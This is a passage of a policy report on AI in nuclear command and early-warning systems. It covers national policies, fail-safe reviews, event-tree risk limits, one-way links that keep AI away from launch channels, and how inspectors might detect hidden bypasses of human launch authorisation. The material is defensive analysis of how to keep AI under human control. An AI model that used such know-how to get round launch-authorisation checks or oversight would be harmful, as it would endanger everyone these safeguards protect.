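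The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also emphasises competition. It aims at "winning the AI race" through deregulation, infrastructure investment and technological leadership. RSIS points out that the plan does not explain how policies for civilian or conventional military AI should apply to nuclear command. The Biden administration's 2023 declaration on responsible military AI still stood in October 2025, but seemed to be getting little attention.

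A Nuclear Posture Review could have explained which uses of AI the human-in-the-loop promise covers and who makes sure that commanders keep it. Every administration since 1994 had explained its nuclear policy in such a review, but Trump decided to skip it in his second term, according to RSIS. RSIS was unsure how far the 2018 review, from his first term, still applied.

Military officers have been more specific about what they want. The War Zone reports that Air Force and Space Force officers at a 2025 symposium discussed using AI to process intelligence, manage maintenance and logistics, and deliver orders. Discussing AI in a future conflict, Admiral Correll, the head of Strategic Command, said it "already is" present, according to Breaking Defense. The article adds that leaders must be able to trust the information they receive while opponents are trying to distort it. Such speeches give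 a fair idea of the plans, but not of what error rate the command would accept or who could order a system switched off.

### The position of private suppliers

Strategic Command is inviting businesses and universities to join an "NC3 Innovation Alliance", according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*. Companies that join will know they are working on nuclear command, but other suppliers might contribute to nuclear decisions without knowing it.

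Suppose a company sells the Pentagon a general-purpose language model, and an intelligence analyst uses it to summarise intercepted messages for a report. Strategic Command, which GovCIO Media says relies on data from defence intelligence, then includes the report's conclusion in a briefing on whether an opponent is preparing for war. The company and the commander may both be unaware that the model contributed to the briefing.

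The supplier knows how it trained the model and where the model tends to fail, but it usually cannot see how people use it on classified networks. Someone investigating a mistake would need both kinds of information, and the government, which can see how people use the model, may know little about its training. Murphy argues in *Two Black Boxes* that AI developers and nuclear policymakers urgently need to understand more about each other's work.

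A company can refuse to sell its models to the military or limit their use by contract. The Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publicly disputed contract terms in February 2026, and Directive 3000.09 featured prominently in the dispute. But contracts are a weak form of oversight because the supplier may be unable to check how its models are used in classified work, and the government can buy from a competitor. Officials can also reasonably object to a private company deciding how the country defends itself, since voters cannot remove its managers.

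If companies should not make these decisions, the government needs enough testers of its own. In June, Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures to quickly bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers. Using several suppliers makes the government less dependent on any one, and comparing their models could expose some mistakes. But it also gives officials more models to assess, and the standard method for doing so is not due until June 2027.

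### China

China's nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control calls for human control of weapons "to prevent unauthorized actions", in the translation quoted by the Arms Control Association. This purpose is fairly narrow, because if a warning system gave Xi false information and officers obeyed the order that resulted, no unauthorised action would have occurred. The sentence also does not specify who must test such a system.

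China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, does not mention military uses. RSIS contrasts the plan's emphasis on governance frameworks and international norms with the American emphasis on faster progress. Outsiders can therefore infer little about how China oversees AI in its nuclear forces from its interest in rules for civilian AI.

Chinese experts write about military AI, and RSIS reports a debate among them about using it to understand a military situation, guide weapons precisely and choose missile targets. Their articles show what researchers consider possible, but not what the armed forces have adopted. The researchers may know nothing about the actual warning system, and people who do know probably cannot publish. A Chinese analyst would be seriously mistaken to read Lowther and McGiffin's call for an American dead hand as US policy, and American readers of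 Chinese journals could make the same kind of mistake.

Chinese nuclear scientists and engineers may provide an informal check. They have argued for restraint in the past, but RSIS says their influence has become less certain as Xi has centralised power. If they have lost influence, a leader who wanted a faster or more automated system might hear fewer objections.

China is also still building its early-warning system, so it can include trained software from the start, whereas American engineers would have to add it to a decades-old network. As long as China keeps most of its warheads apart from their missiles, people would probably have time to discover an error in the new system. If China moves towards launch on warning, how well it tests the system will matter much more.

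### Russia

In its report for the 2026 NPT conference, Russia says more about who is in charge. It promises "strict oversight at the level of the country's highest military and political leadership", according to the Arms Control Association's translation. Those leaders can also order the armed forces to adopt a system, so their oversight is not independent. The promise does not specify what officers must test or whether anyone below the leadership could stop a system from entering service.

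In its December 2024 comments to the UN, Russia suggested several ways to exercise human control over weapons that use AI. It also objected to undefined terms in international agreements, including "predictability, reliability, traceability" and "meaningful human control".

Engineers can give some of these words a precise meaning. A reliability standard could set a maximum number of false alarms per 10,000 checks. A traceability standard could require that a crew be able to find the sensor readings behind any warning. Schuler notes that the Pentagon's principles already require military AI to be traceable and reliable, but such general principles do not set any numbers either.

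A government could test its systems strictly and still refuse to let other countries define the tests, so Russia's objection does not show that its engineers skip them. But without an agreed or published standard, outsiders have nothing to compare Russian practice with.

### What the silence could mean

Mennesson and Harjani consider neglect and deliberate ambiguity as explanations for the silence of Washington and Beijing. A third possibility is that the governments keep AI secret out of habit, as they do most other details of nuclear command. Silence is consistent with all three explanations, but other evidence might show which is right.

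| Evidence | Inattention | Ordinary secrecy | Deliberate ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal rules on AI in nuclear systems | Few or none | Detailed | Detailed |
| Confidential talks with a rival | Officials arrive unprepared | Officials may explain general procedures | Officials avoid specifics |
| Uses that nobody is planning | Officials rule them out once someone asks | Officials are usually willing to rule them out | Officials refuse to rule them out |
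| Public hints about powerful systems | Few, and inconsistent | Rare | Frequent, but vague |

In the United States, the explanation may differ between uses of AI. US leaders have openly promised to keep AI from making launch decisions, which a government would not do if it wanted rivals to fear an automated response. Secrecy explains why the government does not publish details of its warning software. The lack of a common standard for checking AI-generated intelligence looks more like inattention, since a government with a good secret standard would presumably have told its analysts to use it.

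China has clearly thought about the subject, since its officials discussed it with the Americans in 2024, resisted a broad commitment and later accepted a narrow one. It is harder to tell whether its silence about the software in its nuclear systems is routine secrecy or deliberate ambiguity. China does not publish the size of its arsenal either, so this silence is normal. But secrecy is also useful to a country with a fairly small force, because an attacker that does not know how many weapons exist cannot be sure of having found them all.

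Russia has also objected in detail to particular terms, which makes inattention unlikely. It may be trying to keep its options open. But Soviet leaders hid Perimeter even though doing so undermined its value as a deterrent, which is a reason not to assume that Russian secrecy always has a strategic purpose.

Internal records could eventually help show whether a policy was left unclear deliberately or through inattention. Evidence that officials wrote a clear policy and then removed it from a public document to worry a rival would be good evidence of deliberate ambiguity. Inattention would be the better explanation if the records showed that no one had been responsible for the policy.

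### The case for secret review

A government may have good procedures that outsiders cannot see. Publishing a warning system's test results could show an opponent how to fool it. The American armed forces have long had procedures for certifying nuclear equipment, and these could catch problems with AI even if no law mentions AI. Congress can also question officials in closed hearings. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to give Congress an unclassified explanation of each waiver but allows it to put sensitive details in a classified annex.

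Secret review can work even in an authoritarian state. If Surikov's account of the Soviet automatic trigger is true, an officer with enough authority and an adviser willing to object stopped the system without any involvement from the public or a foreign government.

Secrecy can also hide weak reviews. If a leader wanted an AI system in service quickly, its reviewers could face the kind of pressure the White House put on the CIA in 1969 over Soviet missile tests, and people outside government would have no chance to object. Above all, reviewers need to be able to refuse to approve a system without losing their jobs or their budget.

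Even an excellent review of nuclear command systems might miss AI used outside them. The analyst who wrote the false report about the Chinese ship was using a chatbot in Special Operations Command, and officials responsible for nuclear safety would have had no obvious reason to inspect it there.

A government could keep its test results secret and still reveal that a review exists, who leads it and whether that person can stop a system. Revealing these facts would not help an opponent to attack anything, so the need to protect sensitive designs does not explain why China and Russia have not published even this much.

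## Safeguards a nuclear-armed state can adopt alone

A nuclear-armed state can make a mistaken launch less likely without a treaty or a rival's cooperation. It can inspect its own systems, change how they handle information from AI, and plan so that its leaders never have to launch within minutes. Competition need not prevent such restraint, because many of these measures mainly protect the state that adopts them, which gives it a reason to act even if its rivals do not.

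### Fail-safe reviews

In 1958 the chief of staff of the US Air Force described a plan for launching bombers during an alert. The crews would turn back before reaching their targets unless they received a specific order to continue, so a broken radio would not lead to an attack. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) gives this as one of the first uses of "fail safe" for nuclear operations. The term now covers any safeguard against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent check of a state's nuclear systems for ways they could lead to such use.

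Berghofer knows of only two comprehensive reviews, both American. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up the first at the urging of Senator Sam Nunn, and Ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick led it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) reports in its *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) that the committee took briefings from outside experts, considered dissenting views and used red teams, which look for weaknesses by thinking like an attacker.

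*Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) reports that the committee endorsed more than 50 steps. The best documented is a coded lock for the missiles on American submarines, which the Navy finished installing in 1996 or 1997. Most of the others are still secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many the Pentagon acted on.

Congress ordered the second fail-safe review in the defence act for 2022 because of new threats in cyberspace, space and information warfare. The reviewers finished in 2024 and Congress received a briefing, according to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*. As of October 2025, Berghofer had found no public statement from the Trump administration about the review or how it would use the findings.

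The first review is weak evidence that competing states will examine themselves, because its committee believed the threat of a massive surprise attack had virtually disappeared. The second is stronger evidence because Congress ordered it when relations with Russia and China were much worse.

In September 2026 NTI called for a new generation of reviews that take account of AI. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (NTI, 2026) argues that three assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer be valid: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that engineers can test them adequately, and that human judgement remains central to decisions. A lock on a missile may stay sound for years, but software changes much faster. A program updated four times a year would have changed at least 120 times in the thirty years or more between the two American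 reviews.

Such a review would need both AI developers and nuclear operators because, as NTI notes, many in each group do not understand the other's field. The earlier reviewers had access to classified information but did not belong to the nuclear organisations they examined. For the second review, NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* recommended substantial input from private companies and scientists. Some of the people best qualified to review AI may work for companies that sell models to the Pentagon, so the government would have to keep them from judging their employers' products.

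The second review covered nuclear weapons, their command system and the systems that warn of attack. A review of AI would also need to cover intelligence and conventional systems, as Shanahan recommends.

Reviewers also need a way to bypass officials who dislike their findings. In 1990, a panel on nuclear weapons safety proposed permanent red teams to the U.S. Congress. The teams would normally work with weapon designers but could take unresolved safety disputes directly to the secretaries of defense and energy.

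A review takes officers' time and gives more people access to secrets, but does not itself slow a launch or weaken a weapon. This may explain its appeal in rival countries. The people who signed the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* in February 2026 included a former commander of India's nuclear forces, a former head of Pakistan's army and the president of a Chinese research institute. They asked every nuclear-armed state to strengthen its safeguards, and suggested reviews as one way to do so. Officials from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan have also attended NTI's workshops, but none of these governments has announced an American-style review.

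France already publishes a good deal about how it controls its nuclear weapons. Its defence code separates the officials who keep nuclear weapons secure from those who would carry out a launch, and the government reports to parliament on these arrangements. Berghofer considers this proof that a state can explain its safeguards without giving away secrets.

### Setting a limit on risk

A review needs a standard for deciding whether a system is safe enough. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that requiring a human in the loop is a poor standard because it does not indicate how likely an accident is. They would instead estimate the risk from the whole system, including its people, older equipment and AI. Their overall goal is for AI not to increase the risk of nuclear use, and as an example they suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million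 per year.

This approach comes from nuclear power. American regulators once specified the safety equipment a reactor needed without calculating how likely an accident was. By 1986 they had a numerical benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation, and designers could choose how to meet it. As early as 1950, a safety committee said that evidence of a one-in-a-million chance of disaster would ease its concerns, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

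To calculate the risk, Saltini and Pan propose an event tree, a diagram that starts with something going wrong and follows each way the system might catch it or miss it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning program falsely reports an attack ten times a year. Automatic checks miss one false report in 100, operators miss one in 100 of the rest, and leaders would order a launch on one in 1,000 of the reports that reach them. The expected rate of accidental launches is 10 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 a year, or one every million years.

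| Arrangement | Automatic checks miss | Operators miss | Risk of an accidental launch per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators read the original sensor data | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| Operators read a summary by the same program | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Operators read the original data, and a separate sensor catches 98 per cent of the remaining errors | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 million |

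All three arrangements keep a human in the loop, but the second is 2,500 times riskier than the third. Only the third meets the limit, which must also cover other causes of an accidental launch, such as a stolen code or an exercise mistaken for an attack.

The limit and the overall goal can also conflict. If a state's old warning system carried a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year and AI reduced it to 1 in 100,000, the country would be safer, but the risk would still be a hundred times the limit. A sensible regulator would allow the improvement and keep pressing for further reductions.

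If all nine nuclear-armed states exactly met the limit of 1 in 10 million per year for a century, the chance of at least one accidental launch would still be about 1 in 11,000.

No state could prove from experience that it met this limit. To be 95 per cent sure that the risk is below 1 in 10 million per year, it would need about 30 million years without an accidental launch. The nuclear-armed states have about 500 years of experience when each country's years are added together. With no accidental launch in that time, the same level of confidence shows only that the risk is below roughly 0.6 per cent per year, which is 60,000 times the limit.

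Engineers can test some branches of the tree separately. If operators caught every false report in about 300 realistic exercises, that would support the claim that they miss fewer than one in 100. But nobody can run 300 realistic tests of whether a president would launch. Small errors in the estimates also multiply. If three of the probabilities are each three times as high as analysts think, the risk is 27 times as high.

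Analysts can also leave an important event out of an event tree. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, an expert committee found that the accidents at Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl all began with events the plants' designers had not planned for, NEI Magazine reported. The committee saw this as a reason to use more risk assessment, but it is also a warning about event trees, which contain only the events analysts have imagined.

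Saltini and Pan accept much of this. They say the method measures human and organisational failures poorly, and that regulators have therefore kept some fixed requirements and several layers of protection. They also think states may be unable to put a reliable number on the risk, but that trying would still show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

A numerical limit therefore seems more useful for comparing two designs than for declaring one of them safe. The table's most useful result, that operators should see the original data, would hold even if every probability were wrong by a factor of ten. It matters who does the calculation, because a government under pressure might choose optimistic estimates until a system it wanted passed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes that several agencies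 write the framework, including Strategic Command, which would also use many of the systems. An independent review would be a useful check on the agencies' numbers.

### Keeping warning systems separate

As the false-alarm calculation showed, a second sensor adds much less protection if it shares a model with the first. A state can prevent this by keeping at least one route from sensor to commander free of the software the others use. If it uses AI on two routes, different teams could train the models on different data. Testers could then give both models the same misleading input and see whether both fail.

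Keeping a second warning route that doesn't rely on AI requires duplicate equipment and staff who can still work without it. If only one route reports an attack, commanders may spend several of the few minutes they have to decide finding out why. A state still has a strong selfish reason to accept this delay, because launching in response to a false alarm would probably bring real missiles in return.

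Experts interviewed for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) saw greater confidence in warning as one of the main opportunities from new technology. They also warned that an opponent could use AI and commercial data to identify people with nuclear duties and send each of them tailored threats or false messages. Separate sensors would not solve this problem, because imitated voices could convince crews at two radar sites of the same lie even if their instruments had nothing in common. Crews would therefore need a reliable way to confirm who is calling, as well as a second instrument.

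### Labelling and tracing AI-generated intelligence

Shanahan wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI, which produces text or images, contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. Such a label could have alerted readers of the false report about the Chinese ship.

A label helps only if the reader can also trace a claim to its source. Suppose an intercepted message has a 30 per cent chance of being misleading, and AI summaries of it appear in three reports. A reader who thinks the reports have independent sources would put the chance that all three are wrong at 2.7 per cent, when it is actually 30 per cent. If each claim linked to the original message, the reader could see that there was only one source.

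If an analyst pasted a summary into a new report, the software would also need to copy the summary's record, with the link, the model's name and the instructions the model had received. Investigators could then find every report that depended on a faulty answer and warn the people who had read those reports.

Readers will soon ignore a label for AI use if it covers both a spelling checker and a program that guesses a ship's cargo. A better label would show whether AI translated a source, summarised it or drew a new conclusion. Some readers may also distrust an accurate warning because AI helped to write it.

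*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that the military make reliability and ease of monitoring conditions of purchase. This is cheaper than later adding a system to trace the AI's outputs to their sources. Commanders have good reason to want such tracing, since they might otherwise send troops after a threat that doesn't exist. In conventional targeting, they have less reason to wait for it because a missile truck could escape while they check each source.

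### Technical blocks on escalation

A technical block makes certain actions impossible, whereas a label works only if people read it. For example, a state could send warning data to an AI system through a cable that carries signals in only one direction. The system could show its results on a screen but would have no connection for sending a launch order or raising the alert level.

For decades, nuclear forces have used permissive action links, coded devices that someone must unlock before a weapon can fire. Keeping the codes off every network that AI can reach would stop a faulty program from firing the weapon, even if it wrongly reported an attack.

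Blocks of this kind suit AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions without instructions for each one. Shanahan thinks it will be much harder to enforce what an agent must not do than to direct it towards a task. If an agent has no connection to missile crews, the state does not have to rely on it to follow a written instruction never to contact them.

One-way links barely slow warning systems, because people can still read the screen. They slow communications more, because software that reroutes a president's order around damaged relays has to be able to send messages. A state could let this software choose the order's route but not change its contents or create a new order.

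A more ambitious safeguard would destroy a missile after a mistaken launch. Kirkpatrick's committee examined several designs, including "active enable" and "active destruct". Judging by the names, the first would let a missile continue only if it received a signal, as with the bombers of 1958, while the second would destroy it on command. Either could let an opponent stop retaliation, by jamming the signal in the first case or stealing the code in the second. Little public information exists about whether the United States adopted any of these designs, and a state that feared hackers would have an understandable reason to refuse them.

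### Which safeguards commanders accept

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) sorts nuclear safeguards into three groups to apply them to military AI. Integrity of command means that forces act only on genuine orders. Containment limits how much of the force one hacked or faulty part can affect. Soundness of command means checking the order itself, for example by requiring a second person to approve it or letting subordinates refuse an illegal one.

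| Safeguard | Nuclear example | Possible use with AI | Whom it mainly constrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | Codes that prove an order is genuine | Programs reject any message without a valid digital signature | Hackers and impostors |
| Containment | No one crew can launch the whole force | Warning sites use different models | Intruders and faulty programs |
| Soundness, at lower levels | Two officers must act together to launch | Two analysts must approve an AI-generated warning | Individual officers |
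| Soundness, at the top | A second leader must approve a launch | The same, with both leaders seeing the original data | The president or head of state |

Torges expects commanders to welcome the first two groups because they protect the commander's control. Commanders often resist checks on their own orders, and such checks usually need their consent. The two-person rule fits this pattern, since it stops a lone officer from launching a missile, but the American president can still order a launch without anyone else's approval. Andreasen includes limits on the president's authority to do so among possible fail-safe measures.

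A leader who refuses to let AI share in the launch decision is also unlikely to share it with another person. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to share consequential decisions, and that in China Xi alone has the authority to order a launch. This matters for AI because a second leader might question a false assessment that the first had accepted.

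Automation could weaken existing checks. If software replaced the officers who pass on and carry out orders, nobody below the president would be left to question a suspicious one. Section 1638, the American policy that people must act to carry out the president's decision, helps to prevent this but gives those people no new right to refuse.

### Planning to wait

A false alarm is much less dangerous if leaders do not plan to launch before missiles land. In the first row of the event tree, leaders mistakenly order a launch after 1 in 1,000 of the false reports that reach them. If waiting for evidence of nuclear explosions reduced this to 1 in 100,000, the yearly risk would fall from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 million. This would lower the risk more than the extra sensor in the third row, and it would require no new software.

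How much a state loses by waiting depends on where it keeps its weapons. Suppose an attack would destroy 90 per cent of the warheads in silos and none of those on submarines at sea.

| State | Warheads in silos | Warheads at sea | Left if it launches on warning | Left if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 900 | 1,300 | 940 |
| B | 300 | 50 | 350 | 80 |

A can wait and still destroy any attacker. If B waited, it would lose more than three-quarters of its force and might also have to get its 80 remaining warheads past missile defences. Waiting therefore makes A safer overall, but B would first need more submarines or mobile launchers.

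Waiting also requires leaders and communications that can survive an attack. Otherwise, a state that gives up launch on warning may be tempted to build something like Perimeter. Mobile command posts and hardened radio links are expensive, but they give leaders time in any crisis, whether or not AI is involved.

China may be moving in the opposite direction. In *Lt Gen Gebara Written Posture Statement*, prepared for a congressional committee, Gebara, a US Air Force general, describes a Chinese "move to Launch On Warning". American generals have an interest in stressing Chinese threats, but the new silos and early-warning system described earlier would support such a move. If China is making it partly in response to American sensors and AI, competition is making China's forces quicker to launch just as trained software may be entering their warning systems.

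### Giving up a targeting advantage

A state has the least self-interested reason to limit conventional counterforce. The New Republic argues that assurances about keeping a human in the loop have drawn attention away from "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an opponent's missiles before they take off. A state could bar its targeting software from tracking a rival's nuclear launchers, or require a senior official to approve each search. Either rule would reduce the risk of accidentally threatening nuclear forces during a conventional war, but the state would also give up a chance to destroy missiles that might otherwise hit its own cities.

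A still has a selfish reason to adopt such a limit. If B no longer feared losing its launchers, it might keep its missiles at lower readiness, and A would be safer from B's false alarms. But B cannot see what A's software is searching for, so it would have little reason to lower its readiness because of a promise. A would have given up a military advantage and might get nothing in return. Torges warns that automation can become a "forced move" once a rival adopts it. A commander would have a hard time arguing otherwise in this case, unlike with coded locks or separate radars.

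## Agreements between rivals and the problem of checking them

A government that would limit its AI only if its rival did the same needs an agreement and a way to check whether the rival is keeping it. Cold War treaties dealt mostly with objects that satellites could photograph or inspectors could count, and software is much harder to check. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range missiles has expired, and no treaty has ever limited China's.

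### The talks of 2026

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Its expiry on 5 February 2026 left the two largest arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). The Council for a Livable World, an American arms control group, noted at the time that Russia had offered to keep to the limits if the United States did too. The United States wanted a broader deal covering all Russian nuclear weapons and China's growing stockpile. The official who set out this aim did not explain where talks could take place or what each side would gain, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*.

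Later in February, American officials met Russian and Chinese delegations separately in Geneva, according to TRT World's *US holds high-level nuclear talks with Russia and China in Geneva*. One of the Americans suggested bringing in Britain and France next. China said it was not "fair, reasonable or realistic" to expect it to join three-way talks, Space War reported.

Officials from the five NPT nuclear-weapon states met in New York in the week of 5 October. None of the governments has described what they discussed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). France, which chairs the group, had proposed talks on strategic risks, nuclear testing and the production of material for weapons. The United States and China were also talking quietly about China's arsenal and an American allegation that China carried out a small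 nuclear test in 2020.

On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has one short paragraph on nuclear weapons. It gives no date for the dialogue and does not mention AI. In a small sign of movement, Xi's statement before the meeting left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes.

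Washington and Beijing have made more progress on AI, but through trade officials. In September they held the first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Trump and Xi agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls them a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

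Ten days later, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If this account is accurate, the agreement is much wider than the Biden–Xi statement, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It might cover conventional software that searches for missile launchers. But the source is one American official, and "involved" could mean anything from checking the evidence to pressing a button. Washington and Moscow have announced no comparable dialogue on AI.

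Rivalry has obstructed these talks. China did not follow up a nuclear arms control meeting in November 2023 because it objected to American arms for Taiwan, and the United States broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Agreement on AI is also difficult among allies. A draft of the 2023 American declaration on military AI included a promise of human control over nuclear use. SIPRI reports that the United States removed the promise before the launch because its allies thought the subject needed "much more discussion".

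### What the proposals would do

SIPRI's March 2025 paper sorts existing measures for military AI into four groups, covering awareness, responsibility, safety and security. Many of these measures could apply to nuclear systems, but some would add little. For example, a promise to use AI in accordance with the laws of war means less for a weapon that could hardly ever be used lawfully. SIPRI suggests that states instead agree on how much human control they require and set red lines for which kinds of AI they will put into nuclear forces and how extensively they will use them.

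A red line has to be specific to be useful. China's 2021 position paper on military AI rules out using it to start a war or "pursue hegemony". An inspector could not tell from examining a computer whether it was being used to pursue hegemony, and each side already believes that the other is pursuing it.

In SIPRI's October 2025 report, Su and colleagues recommend that nuclear-armed states identify the features of AI systems that they find destabilising and settle how human control applies to each nuclear function. They also recommend starting with modest goals that states could reach soon. Definitions would be a sensible start, because "NC3" in China mainly means the software used in technical command systems, while the American term also covers sensors and planning, among other things. If the two governments agreed to keep AI out of NC3, they would therefore be committing to different restrictions.

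In July 2026, a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome for governments to act now to avoid the reckless integration of AI into nuclear operations. Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, spoke at the laureates' assembly and later proposed specific steps. Under this proposal, the major nuclear-armed states would formally commit to human control over nuclear use, ideally in a binding agreement. Their experts would discuss "firebreaks", automatic blocks that stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Military officials would report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and independent auditors would check their practices.

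A binding agreement would be harder to abandon than a joint statement but no easier to verify. China would presumably not trust an American auditor's report on American systems, and neither country is likely to let the other's auditors into its command posts.

In November 2026 the magazine Arms Control Today carried two articles on AI in nuclear operations. One, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The other discusses ways to reduce the risks of AI in nuclear operations. The focus on operations is welcome because both sides can train for, and possibly demonstrate, a requirement such as having a warning officer look at the original radar data.

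NTI's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) recommended that the Shenzhen summit produce a senior-level channel on AI and nuclear risk and promises of human control. It also called for better crisis communication between Washington and Beijing and an agreement between them to announce ballistic missile tests in advance. Russia already has such agreements with both countries. China tested a missile over the Pacific in July 2026. Software given advance notice of a test would be less likely to mistake it for an attack.

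Advance notice works only if it reaches the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile fired from a submarine. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the crews.

### Why missiles are easier to inspect than software

Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could each make up to 18 visits a year to the other country's bases, where they could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. Every missile had its own identification number, so inspectors would not count it twice if it was moved between bases. The system depended on political goodwill. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

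Suppose inspectors visit a command post to check that its warning software cannot order a launch. The program shows an alert on a screen and waits for an officer to confirm it. Whether it waits could depend on a single setting, which the staff could change an hour after the inspectors leave. The same program would then act without the officer. The staff could also keep a second version on a pocket-sized drive.

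The inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the program, a short string of characters calculated from all its code and data. Changing even one character of the program would almost certainly change the fingerprint, so the inspectors could compare fingerprints on their next visit without seeing the code. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the approved file still exists. To know that the command post is using it, the inspectors would have to trust the computer that calculates the fingerprint and establish that no other computer does the program's job. Every legitimate update would also change the fingerprint, and a rule that discouraged updates could leave known faults in a warning system.

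Looking inside the program would tell the inspectors more, but an inspection thorough enough to reassure a rival might also help that rival attack. If State B had a copy of State A's warning model, it could test thousands of decoys until it found one that the model missed. Letting B query the model without copying it would slow this search, but each response would still reveal something about the model's weaknesses.

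*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues more optimistically that agreements may be easier to reach on AI in nuclear systems than on AI or nuclear weapons in general. One reason is that armed forces take years to absorb new technology, so an agreement would not become obsolete with each new model. Another is that much AI comes from private companies, whose testing standards are partly public, so governments could refer to these standards without exposing secret programmes.

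The argument about time is strongest for rules that specify where people must act. A requirement that two officers confirm a launch order can outlast dozens of software updates, unlike a ban on a particular model. Public standards would help with a commercial language model that summarises intelligence, but less with a system that classifies missile launches, because that system's training data and most important tests are probably secret.

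### What rivals could check instead

A government can compare what its rival promises with what that rival's officials say elsewhere. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). If the United States had declared that its nuclear command used AI only for maintenance, a Chinese analyst would have good reason to ask for an explanation. But officials exaggerate, and "integral" may mean little more than sorting data.

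States could also exchange written procedures. A useful procedure would specify which instruments a warning officer must consult, who may cancel an alert and what happens if two sensors disagree. A rival could not be sure that crews follow the procedure, but it could look for contradictions between the procedure and their exercises. For example, exercises that repeatedly ended in a simulated launch within 20 seconds of the warning would be inconsistent with a procedure that required a voice conference.

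Inviting foreign observers to an exercise would provide better evidence. They could watch officers receive a false warning, find the error and call off the response. The host would choose a well-trained crew and an easy error, so the exercise would prove that the safeguard can work, but not that every crew uses it.

Satellite images can show some of the equipment and forces that make AI more dangerous, including whether mobile launchers have left their garrisons and whether a country is building radars or missile silos. A state that keeps its warheads apart from its missiles has time to discover a software error, whatever software it uses. Rules about the readiness of nuclear forces may therefore reduce the danger from AI more reliably than rules about AI itself, and arms control experts have decades of experience in checking compliance with readiness rules.

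### A ban on automatic launch orders

Suppose States A and B want to ban AI from launching nuclear weapons. A ban that covered only AI would miss a system like Perimeter, which followed fixed rules, so they agree on wider wording: "No automatic system may create a nuclear launch order, or send one that a person has not authorised for that particular use."

"Launch order" has to mean any message that a missile crew or launcher would accept as valid. Without the phrase "for that particular use", a president could switch on an automatic mode at the start of a crisis and count that as authorisation for everything that followed. The ban would still allow software to choose the route for an order that a person has given and to warn of an attack, so it would not address false warnings.

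Each state then declares the points at which a person must act. If A declares 20 command posts, B's inspectors choose three of them once a year, and the crews there use a simulated order to show that nothing happens until someone turns a key. The inspectors may look for cables or radio links that bypass the key, but they may not read the warning software.

If A has secretly installed a bypass at four of the 20 posts, the inspectors have a 51 per cent chance of visiting at least one of them. A good bypass is hard to spot. If the inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of finding it at each affected post they visit, their chance of catching A in any one year is about 17 per cent.

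| Posts with a bypass | Chance of detection in one year | Chance of detection in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 17% | 61% |
| 1 of 20 | 4.5% | 21% |

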